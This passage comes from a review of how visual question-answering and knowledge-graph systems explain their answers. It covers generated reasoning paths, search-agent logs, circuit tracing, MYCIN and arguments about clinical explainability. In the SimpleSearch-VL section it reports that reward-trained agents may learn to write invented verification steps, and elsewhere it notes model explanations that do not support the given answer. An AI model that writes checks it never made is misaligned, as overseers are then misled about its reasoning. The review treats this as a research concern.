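- Asked where in Canada a ski resort was, the Llama version named Whistler, British Columbia, in its explanation. Its list of answers included "alberta", the commonest reference answer.
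- Asked how strong the wind was at a beach full of kites, the model explained that the picture could not settle the matter, then listed "20 mph", "very", "100mph" and "strong".
- Asked which object in a living room was for play, the Qwen version explained that none of them was, then answered "sofa", which was the reference answer.
- For the ships, the Llama version named the Mediterranean and then listed "pacific", "atlantic" and "red sea".

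One would expect mismatches like these if the training data paired reference answers with explanations that did not support them. In the ski-resort example, Qwen's explanation refers to "ground truth paths provided", although the model receives only the image and the question at that stage, so it was probably imitating its training text.

The lists also make the accuracy figures hard to interpret. On OK-VQA, an answer gets full marks if it matches at least three of the recorded answers, and neither version of the paper explains how that rule applies to a list. If a match on any item counts, the fine-tuned models had several attempts at a question. In five of the eleven outputs, the first item was not the most common reference answer, and one list of places in Canada began with Montana, a US state. The two FVQA examples, from the earlier version and the published one, contain single answers,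 so StaR-KVQA's 4.4-point lead over the best rival on that dataset may be a better guide to its accuracy.

The earlier version called the model's reasoning "faithful" and "verifiable". In the more cautious published version, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's traces are "not guaranteed to be the most intuitive or fully faithful explanations". They explain that the ranking step gives priority to the answer, and that only the comparison of words and the model's own judgement check an explanation against its paths.

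### A relation that nobody looked up

The path *ship.hull_number → ship.name* looks like a database query, but StaR-KVQA generated it one token at a time, like the rest of its text, without querying a database. Its explanation mentions only the ship that sank. A real query for ships with the number L3005, run on a graph that listed both Sir Galahads, would return both, and the user would see that the number alone could not identify the ship.

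Its paths also name relations but no particular things. "L3005", "Sir Galahad" and "Falkland Islands" appear only in the explanation. The first came from the picture and the others from the model's weights. Because a relation in such a path is only a string, it doesn't have to exist in any graph or relate to the picture. For the living room, the Gemma version wrote *people.group → people.activity → meditation.practice*, but its explanation for the sofa didn't mention meditation.

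| | Retrieved path | Generated path |
|---|---|---|
| Where a link comes from | A stored triple | The model's predictions of the next token |
| If the link is not in the graph | The search cannot return it | The model can still write it |
| If several entities fit | The query can return all of them | The model may mention only one |
| How to correct a false link | Edit or delete the triple | There is no entry to edit |

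Either kind of path can be irrelevant to the question, as GATHER's path from a lamp to a seagull was. Graph-Constrained Reasoning falls between the two columns because its model generates the path but can write only links that the graph contains.

Defenders of written paths can fairly reply that the ship example supports them. If the model had answered only "atlantic", a reader would have had no steps to check. Because it named the ship and the war, a reader could find the problem within minutes with a web search. This is an advantage only if someone does the search and doesn't take the arrows as a sign that the system has already done it.

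### A graph made from the photograph

Citing evidence is a way to do some of that searching in advance. *GraphLoom* (Ali, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model facts from a small graph made for each photograph. A multimodal model first writes a description of the scene. A second model turns the description into triples, and the system keeps those with a confidence score of at least 0.5. It then adds related facts from ConceptNet and Visual Genome, a collection of relations between things in photographs. For the giraffes, the description might yield (giraffe, stands in, enclosure), and ConceptNet might add (giraffe, is-a, animal).

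GraphLoom uses embeddings to find the triples most similar to the image and question, and retrieves 38 of them on average. Most systems would paste these into the prompt. GraphLoom instead converts each triple into two memory slots, one indexed by its subject and one by its relation. Before the language model writes each token, a small network called a router scores every slot $j$:

$$\rho_j = u_j + \beta \log\frac{\hat{c}_j}{1 - \hat{c}_j}$$

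Here $u_j$ is the slot's estimated usefulness for the next token, $\hat{c}_j$ is its estimated reliability, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much reliability counts. If $\beta$ is 1, a slot with usefulness 1.0 and reliability 0.5 scores 1.0, and a slot with usefulness 0.5 and reliability 0.9 scores 2.7, so the more reliable slot ranks higher. The language model receives the four highest-scoring slots for that token.

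A developer could log those four slots for every token of the answer, which would be far more specific than a list of everything the system retrieved. But GraphLoom also gives the model a compressed summary that mixes the question, the retrieved facts and the image, so a fact in none of the four slots may still affect the answer. The model's own knowledge may affect it too. On a set of questions about text, tables and images, removing both outside sources of facts lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 55.2%, so most of the right answers probably did not depend on those sources.

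GraphLoom drafts an answer, splits it into claims, checks each one against the evidence and rewrites those without support. Using a different checking program, Ali and colleagues found that 10.5% of claims lacked support, compared with 14.8% when the model received the evidence as ordinary text. Three researchers also judged 300 outputs by hand and found 68.5% free of unsupported claims, compared with 61.0% for ordinary text.

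These figures measure whether the evidence supports the answer, and the rewriting step can improve them even if the model didn't use the evidence to write the draft. The step mostly made the wording fit the evidence. When Ali and colleagues removed it, the share of unsupported claims on the text, table and image questions rose from 10.5% to 13.9%, but accuracy fell by only half a point.

The evidence can be wrong about the picture. If the first model describes the giraffes as zebras, then (zebra, stands in, enclosure) enters the graph, and the checking program will count a claim about zebras as supported because the description is part of its evidence. The part of the graph that describes the photograph is generated text in the form of triples, so a path retrieved from the graph may combine a stored fact with a model's mistake. GraphLoom records the source of each triple for the router, so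 it could display that source beside each fact.

GraphLoom answered 70.5% of OK-VQA questions correctly, 21 points below the score reported for StaR-KVQA. The two papers' scores are not comparable, because Ali and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 69.5% on the benchmark and Wen and colleagues put it at 80.5%.

### Agents that decide when to search

GraphLoom retrieves facts for every question, whether or not the model needs them. *Learning to Search* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DBAgent, which answers questions about images. It is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses its own next action. At each turn, DBAgent writes its reasoning and then chooses to search Wikipedia's images, search Wikipedia's text, describe the photograph or answer. Search results go into its context, and it chooses again.

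To train it, Chen and colleagues first gave each question to a model without tools. If the model failed, a judge that had the right answer decided why. The training example then continued with an image search if the model had not recognised the thing in the picture, or with a text search if it had recognised the thing but lacked a fact about it. For example, given a photograph of an unfamiliar flower, an image search might find the species, and a text search could then find where it grows.

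After this training, the share of questions the model answered without searching fell from 64.8% to 5.4%. Its accuracy rose from 24.4% to 48.7% on InfoSeek and from 23.9% to 45.2% on E-VQA, two sets of questions about less familiar things.

DBAgent's log shows every query, every passage retrieved and the reasoning written between them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the evidence supported each correct answer. GPT-4o judged that it did for about 85% of them, up from about 43% before training.

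They also ran something close to a deletion test. They took the questions for which DBAgent had found the right article and answered correctly, then gave the underlying model only the image and the question. It still answered 32.8% correctly on E-VQA and 35.1% on InfoSeek. The retrieved evidence appears to have been necessary for the other two-thirds or so, which is a good result for this approach. For the third that the model could answer without the evidence, DBAgent's answer may have come from the article or from the model's weights, and the log would look the same either way.

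Finding the right source did not guarantee a right answer either. DBAgent answered 70.4% of questions correctly when it had found the right article. When Chen and colleagues gave it the right article for every InfoSeek question, it answered only 62.1% correctly. A reader who sees an appropriate Wikipedia page in the log still has to check that the answer is on it.

An agent's decision not to search is harder to check. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for searching only when it is uncertain about what the picture shows or about the facts. This avoids needless searches, but when the agent is confident and wrong, its log contains no source that a reader could use to find the error.

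### What a search log leaves out

The searches in a log actually happened, with the agent sending a query and a tool returning a result. The reasoning between them is generated text, with the same weakness as StaR-KVQA's explanations. Another agent's training shows how such text can lose its connection to the decisions it seems to explain.

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleSearch-VL*, wanted an agent to check that pictures found online matched the user's photograph. An image search can return a convincing title and web address for an object that only looks similar. Their search tool therefore also returns a small copy of the matching picture, which the agent can compare with the user's photograph before it relies on the page. A human reader can use the copy to make the same comparison.

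To teach the agent to do this, Dai and colleagues took recorded searches, kept the queries and results, and rewrote the reasoning so that it displayed the checks. In those training examples, the written check came after the decision it appears to justify. The agent may learn from them to make real checks, or it may learn to write sentences that sound like checks. The next stage of training cannot tell these apart, because it gives each attempt $\tau$ the reward

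$$r(\tau) = 0.5\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{format}}(\tau) + \mathbf{1}_{\text{answer}}(\tau)$$

where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the attempt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An attempt with the right format and the right answer earns 1.5, whether its reasoning is accurate or invented. The method did improve performance, by about 16 points on average over the same models used as search agents without this training, so the agents learned something of value. The scores alone don't reveal whether the written checks were part of it.

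*SearchEyes* (2026) moves towards rewarding the route as well as the answer. It trains an agent in an artificial search environment built from a knowledge graph, and uses the graph to set reference points for rewarding individual steps. But the agent itself receives text, such as excerpts from documents, so its log contains those excerpts instead of the graph's links.

Even the evidence in a log may not be the original source. When SimpleSearch-VL opens a web page, it summarizes whatever seems relevant to its goal, and later steps work from the summary. In *Visual-Seeker* (2026), a separate language model writes the summary. If the summary omits a qualification or adds a detail from the model's own weights, the final answer can match the logged evidence but contradict the page. Unlike a path written from memory, though, the log contains the page's address, so a reader can open the page and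 check the summary against it.

Some evidence is visual. The agent in *ModalSearcher* (2026) chooses as it goes whether to search for text or pictures, and a picture it finds can guide its next search. A reader can look at that picture, but the log will not show which detail the agent relied on. Ahab's triples likewise did not show which pixels had led to "giraffe".

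## The view that the path can be recovered from inside the model

An agent's log records what it fetched and wrote, but not the arithmetic that produced its answers. When a language model says that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may have first identified the state as Texas, or it may have learned to link the two cities directly. Some researchers look for the connection in the numbers the model computes, so that they don't have to rely on what it writes.

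These numbers are activations, the values a network computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike a model's weights, they change from one question to the next. In a language model, each token has its own list of activations, which each layer updates in two ways. Attention moves information from one token to another. Blocks of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each token's list separately, and those in the early layers seem to supply many of the facts a model recalls.

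Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the standard that explanations of a model's internal states have usually had to meet. Researchers propose an explanation of what a state does, change that state, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A wrong explanation should fail this test, however convincing it sounds.

### Reading activations and replacing them

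The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from the activations at one layer. If a probe can identify giraffe photographs using layer 15 but not layer 3, the model probably recognises giraffes somewhere in between.

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* summarises earlier research on text models, which found that a model's later layers often didn't use the right intermediate entity even when the model had retrieved it. A probe could therefore find "Texas" in a model that reached "Austin" by another route.

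Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its activations by patching, which means replacing some activations with others and letting the model continue. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) applied patching to questions that need two facts in a row. In text models, the lower layers worked out the intermediate entity and the upper layers used it to find the answer. When a model failed, the intermediate entity might have emerged only after the layers that held the second fact. The researchers copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one to give the model another chance to use the entity, and this often produced the right answer.

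### Tracing Dallas to Austin

Probes and patches require researchers to guess what to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed circuit tracing, which is meant to find the steps without such a guess (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they call one that responds to passages about Texas a "Texas" feature. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

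Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers fix its attention at the original model's values and add corrections for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The direct contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.0 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2, the total input is 3.2, and a reader can see where each part came from. The full set of connections forms an attribution graph, which can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour the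 graph explained.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". After they had grouped related features by hand, the main routes looked like this:

```
Dallas  → Texas         → say Austin → "Austin"
capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
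```

The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by changing the same features in the original:

| Change inside the model | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that were not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from tracing a similar prompt about Oakland. The third result is good evidence that the step through Texas helped produce the answer, because the model completed the second hop correctly for a state the prompt never mentioned.

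The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the answer had more than one source of support, as with Ahab's two paths for the giraffe photograph. A report that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin would be true but incomplete.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. Even for those examples, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. An experienced researcher usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for the tests. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from several other organisations have since replicated and extended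 the method.

### Recognising a picture too late

Answering a question about a photograph also takes two hops. The model has to recognise what the picture shows and then recall a fact about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) investigated why models that succeed at the first hop often fail at the second.

They built 15,000 questions from Wikipedia images and first asked each multimodal model to name the thing in the picture. If it was wrong, they discarded the question for that model. They continued until they had 1,000 usable questions per model, then compared its answers with those of a text-only language model that received the name in words. Where possible, this was the language model from which developers had built the multimodal one. Of the 14 multimodal models, 11 did worse with the picture. These are some of the results:

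| Multimodal model | Text only, name given | Picture | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large | 68% | 56% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% |

Venhoff and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. If a question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early MLPs can retrieve facts about the glacier, including that it is in Argentina. The LLaVA models attach an image encoder to an existing language model with relatively little further training, and a photograph enters in a form that the early layers can't use to retrieve these facts. The model recognises the glacier only in the middle layers, after the MLPs that would have supplied "Argentina".

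Probes supported this account. In three LLaVA models, the probes identified the object in a picture poorly from the early layers and much better from the middle layers on. In Gemma and Qwen, which had far more training on images, the probes did well at every layer. Another test measured which parts of each network mattered for correct answers. The text-only models relied on early layers at the entity's name and on later layers at the end of the prompt. Gemma and Qwen also relied on both sites for pictures, but the LLaVA models relied only on the later one.

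To test causation, Venhoff and colleagues took, for each LLaVA model, 100 questions that it had answered wrongly and its text-only counterpart had answered correctly. They copied the outputs of the text model's early MLPs into the multimodal model at the position where a calculation predicted the largest effect. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% for a randomly chosen position.

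The copied outputs probably contained the missing facts, so this test shows more clearly what the LLaVA models lacked than why. Back-patching tests the timing more directly, because it sends the model's own late recognition of the picture through the early layers again, but it corrected only 13% of the failures. This doesn't refute the timing explanation, since late activations may be in a form that early layers can't use, but it leaves most of the failures unexplained.

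The results of asking the models to reason in writing fit the explanation better. Once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is in its input as text, and the early layers can process it like any other name. With written reasoning, Pixtral-Large came within one percentage point of its text-only counterpart, which scored 72% under the same conditions, but the smallest LLaVA model got slightly worse.

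### Failures that late recognition does not explain

Later studies separate late recognition from simpler problems. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four open models on celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings and species, after removing questions that any of the models could answer without the picture. One model wrongly answered that the moth in a photograph was native to the east coast of North America. When asked whether it was a pale tussock moth, a species from Europe and Asia, the model answered yes, so it had recognised the moth but got its native range wrong.

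In such cases Vo and colleagues repeated the question with the name included. If the model then answered correctly, it had the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture, which is the failure Venhoff and colleagues studied. This happened on 13 to 21% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. On 37 to 64% of questions, the model recognised the thing but still failed when given its name, which suggests that it lacked the fact.

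Vo and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish these two failures before the model had written anything. The best scored 53.5 on average, where random guessing scored 49.8 and a perfect probe would score 100. Looking inside the model therefore gave almost no information about whether it lacked a fact or had failed to recall it. Asking the question again with the name in it was simpler and, by their definition, determined which failure had occurred.

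Recognition appears to be the main difficulty for newer models that reason at length before they answer. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined four such models in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* and attributed 76.3% of their errors to naming the wrong thing. When the question supplied the right name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Vo and colleagues found fewer recognition failures, perhaps partly because confirming a suggested name is easier than producing one.

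A distinctive detail helped these models more than a general description did. Min and colleagues inserted text into reasoning that had ended in a wrong name and let the model continue. A clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points when they added it before the first wrong guess. A general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. The experiment changed only readable text, so it needed no transcoder, but it doesn't show how the model got from the keys to Saint Peter.

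Better recognition of what is pictured would not help a model that lacks the relevant fact. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of questions about how a pictured thing relates to other things. The model answered 6% and 11% of the questions correctly from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question named the thing. Adding facts from a knowledge graph raised the scores to 15% and 22%.

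### Circuits that begin with an image

Circuit tracing might also show how a model gets from the picture to "giraffe", a step missing from Ahab's triples. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the nouns and adjectives in captions back to small regions of the image.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B. Features that respond to text are fairly easy to label, but those that respond to parts of an image are harder, so the researchers mapped which regions the image encoder had attended to and had human experts piece the circuits together. They found that features combining what something looks like with what it means appeared only in the higher layers. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, Venhoff and colleagues' probes could identify objects from the early layers.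 The two results may be compatible, since a probe can combine information that no single feature contains.

Yang and colleagues also changed features and observed the effects, but in the replacement model, and a change that works in a replacement model may not work in the model people use. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California is stronger evidence because the original model then wrote "Sacramento".

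### Attention as a sign of grounding

A cheaper approach is to measure how much attention the answer pays to the supplied facts. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, gave two language models questions about films, each with about 20 triples from a knowledge graph. Their first measure takes the attention on the triples that connect the question to the answer, $\alpha_{\text{path}}$, and subtracts the attention on everything else:

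$$\text{PRD} = \text{average of } (\alpha_{\text{path}} - \alpha_{\text{other}})$$

The average covers all layers, attention units and answer tokens. If 85% of the attention goes to the path, the result is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The second measure compares the model's activations as it writes the answer with its activations for the triples. A high similarity suggests that the answer reflects the supplied facts.

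Given one wrong and one right answer, a detector that used both measures assigned the higher risk to the wrong one about 83 to 85% of the time. But it also used surface cues such as answer length and the number of commas. Without these cues, the figure fell to 66 or 67%. With attention alone, it was 55% for one model and 51% for the other, where 50% is chance.

The error rate was highest, at 22.2%, when both attention to the path and similarity to the triples were low. Li and colleagues had instead expected errors when attention was too concentrated on the path. Their definition of the path also requires the correct answer, which a system in use would not have. The detector learned to predict whether answers were wrong, so a correct answer would count as a success even if the model had produced it from memory without using the triples. All the questions needed only one hop, so the results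 provide little evidence about longer paths.

### A graph that stands in for the model

An older idea was to explain a language model through a separate, readable graph. *LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took the words of a multiple-choice question, fetched related concepts from ConceptNet and kept those that the language model scored as most relevant. A graph neural network gave each concept an attention weight. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then turned the highest-weighted concepts into a paragraph on why the system chose its answer and rejected the others.

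The graph did affect some answers. With an older language model, RoBERTa, the system scored about 7 points higher on one question set than language models without a graph. With Llama 2, adding the graph changed test accuracy by a point or less on both sets. With both models, the language model's embedding also fed directly into the choice of answer, so the most heavily weighted concepts may not have been the reason for that choice.

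Experts and 50 members of the public gave high ratings to explanations for 20 questions, and the experts scored them 0.95 out of 1 for trustworthiness. GPT-4 graded the faithfulness of the explanations by reading them. None of these ratings came from changing the model and checking the effect, so they measured how plausible the explanations were.

### How far the replacement matches the original

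Circuit tracing also depends on a replacement for the original model. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. That is a large gap, even allowing for their exclusion of easy prompts. They close it by adding corrections for each prompt, but nobody can interpret these corrections. On one prompt, a disguised request for malware, corrections made up nearly all of the graph where the request appeared, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused.

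Two models can also produce the same output by different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each layer after that. Transcoders may have even more trouble with images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image encoder kept most of its performance when transcoders replaced a few late layers, but lost accuracy when they replaced every layer for the whole image.

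Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B beside the correct option, but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that choice happened in the attention.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce this labour with natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld describe and criticise. One network describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. In one test, the description of a model's activation mentioned a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference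 between the two to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They argue that this repeats the problem with written reasoning, because the output is again fluent text that someone has to check by other means. Anthropic itself looks for themes across the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and confirms findings with other methods.

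### A recalled fact has no source

Even a complete circuit for the Dallas prompt would show only connections between features, not the documents from which the model learned that Austin is the capital of Texas.

The graph can point to a source if the source is in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a passage that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended at "Aunt". It predicted "Sally", and the graph linked the prediction to the earlier "Sally". In a system that retrieves documents, the same method might show which words of a passage an answer came from, but not why the model attended to them.

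## The view that tested performance matters more than a visible path

Someone who traced every connection behind a model's answer that Austin is the capital of Texas would know how the model got there, but would still need an atlas to check the answer. Some doctors and researchers conclude that people should trust a system because it has done well on many cases with known answers, whether or not it can show a path.

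The paths shown by older systems also explained less than people tend to remember. Ahab's path began only after image networks had identified giraffes in the photograph, and nobody could trace how they had done so. Expert systems, which apply if-then rules collected from specialists, had no such networks, but their builders found a different gap in the explanations.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

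MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. Here is one of its rules, slightly simplified:

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative,
      and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital
THEN  there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8)
      that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae
```

"Gram-negative" is a result of a standard stain, and a facultative organism can grow with or without oxygen. In the rule, 0.8 rates how strongly the conclusion follows if the conditions are definitely true.

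MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could help, took their conditions as new goals, and asked the doctor for facts it needed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe the record it kept, called a history tree. Part of one looked roughly like this:

```
What is the organism?
└── Rule 003: what category does it belong to?
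    └── Rule 037: did the patient catch it in hospital?
```

When MYCIN displayed the last of these questions, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then went one step up the tree and printed Rule 037, the rule above, separating the three conditions it had already established from the one the question was about. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN went up to Rule 003. If the doctor typed HOW, it went down the tree. When asked how it had established that the organism was facultative, MYCIN cited Rule 027. When asked the same about the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

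These replays were largely faithful, because MYCIN translated the same rules it ran into English. The exception was the interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rules to try. Programmers had built their own knowledge of the interpreter into each explanation routine instead of having the routines read its code, so a later change to the interpreter could have made the explanations wrong.

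### What the tetracycline rule left out

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the 1983 article "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The students needed to know why the rules were sound, and MYCIN had no record of that. One rule tells the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The reasons behind it form a chain:

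tetracycline → deposits in growing bones → discoloured permanent teeth → undesirable change → don't prescribe

MYCIN could work without the middle steps of the chain because they are the same for every child, but a doctor might need them. If no other available drug would cure a child's dangerous infection, stained teeth might be an acceptable harm, and MYCIN's replay would show the doctor only the child's age.

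Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried competing rules in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the faithful explanation was that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

Clancey described the rules as "links without labels". They did not include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. A knowledge graph would label that link, but the triple (E. coli, is-a, bacterium) contains no reason to believe it, so a path of triples can leave out the justification, just as a replay of rules can.

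### A program that kept its reasons

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, makes the same criticism of a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not much higher than the useful one. Swartout compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, the explanation was that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. This explanation was certain to match the code because it was produced directly from it. But it left out the medical reason, which the programmers had used when they wrote the program but had not needed to include in the code.

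Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the dosing program and kept a record of how it did so. It started from two kinds of knowledge:

- Causal facts. For example, high calcium and digitalis each increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm.
- General principles. One was that if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the dose should be lower.

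XPLAIN searched the causal facts for conditions that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. When a doctor asked why the new program needed the potassium level, it could print the causal chain and the resulting decision to reduce the dose.

XPLAIN's printed reason explained why the dose should fall but not by how much. It also depended on causal facts that people had entered and XPLAIN could not justify. Clancey points out that such justification has no natural stopping point, since a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding.

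### The case for trusting a tested system

Defenders of tested performance can argue that MYCIN did well without the better reasons that Clancey and Swartout wanted programs to give. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a study first published in 1979 that compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis with those of five Stanford specialists, three less senior colleagues and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

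The experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, and Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. Still, the experts judged MYCIN's prescriptions, not its explanations, so the result was evidence about the quality of its advice, which no replay of its reasoning could provide. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey wrote that even a rule's justification does not prove the rule correct. The justification helps people later understand why someone wrote the rule, and improve it.

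This argument is most developed in medical ethics. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI has to be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first.

London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood, but doctors had evidence that both drugs helped. Theories about how treatments work are often less reliable than tests of the treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would prevent the cancer's return, until trials showed that this was false. If a hospital chooses a less accurate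 system because its answers can be explained, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that a more accurate one would have avoided. The hospital should therefore test each system on the task it will perform, and use it only for that task.

Human experts can't always explain their reasoning either. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, written by specialists in infectious disease, MYCIN's field, cites the argument that doctors' reasoning is just as opaque. Clancey found that doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful sign.

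### When an accurate explanation misleads

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) restates this view and adds that explanations can do harm. Doctors tend to read them as causal, and may dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know. The paper proposes basing trust in a model on tests of its predictions and studies of how it affects medical decisions.

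Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how such a conflict can arise. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients, having decided for themselves what would cause kidney disease, and trained a model to predict it. On 100,000 further simulated patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.80, which means that if one picks a patient with the disease and one without, it gives the first a higher risk 80% of the time. They then used Shapley values to work out how much each factor contributed to the predictions:

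| Factor | Effect in the simulation | Role in the model | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes the disease by raising blood pressure | Least important factor | The model already has each patient's blood pressure status |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk | Older people are in hospital for many other reasons |
| Insulin | None | Most important factor | Diabetes, which the data leave out, leads to both |

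A doctor who saw that age lowered the predicted risk might reject the model, although the pattern is real among hospital patients. A patient who took the explanation as advice and stopped taking insulin would probably get worse. Carriero and colleagues stress that the same problem arises with models simple enough to read in full. Rudin's three rules about age and past crimes would accurately describe what the model computes but would not show what makes people reoffend.

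The objection is weaker when the path is made of stored facts. A reader can look up a claim about the world such as "Giraffes are herbivorous animals", whereas a risk model's explanation describes patterns in the model's data.

### What a test does not cover

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that testing and explanation can be used together. They agree that an explanation can't replace a trial, but point out that trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date.

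A high average can also hide a serious weakness. A system that correctly answers 96% of 9,800 common questions but only half of 200 questions about rare species still scores 95% overall. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation asks developers to report results for separate groups of patients and to look for gaps in performance, which works for groups that somebody has thought to check.

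Sometimes the cases in a test share a clue that won't be available elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* recounts a 2018 study of a model that seemed good at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognise images from a machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk, and it did much worse on images from other hospitals.

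Defenders of testing can point out that a further test exposed this fault. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar argument about a model for detecting eye disease. It outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images in a Thai hospital with poor lighting. They think better-documented training and testing would reveal such limits, but explaining each output would not. They seem to be right in this case, because showing the path from evidence to answer would not have fixed the poor lighting.

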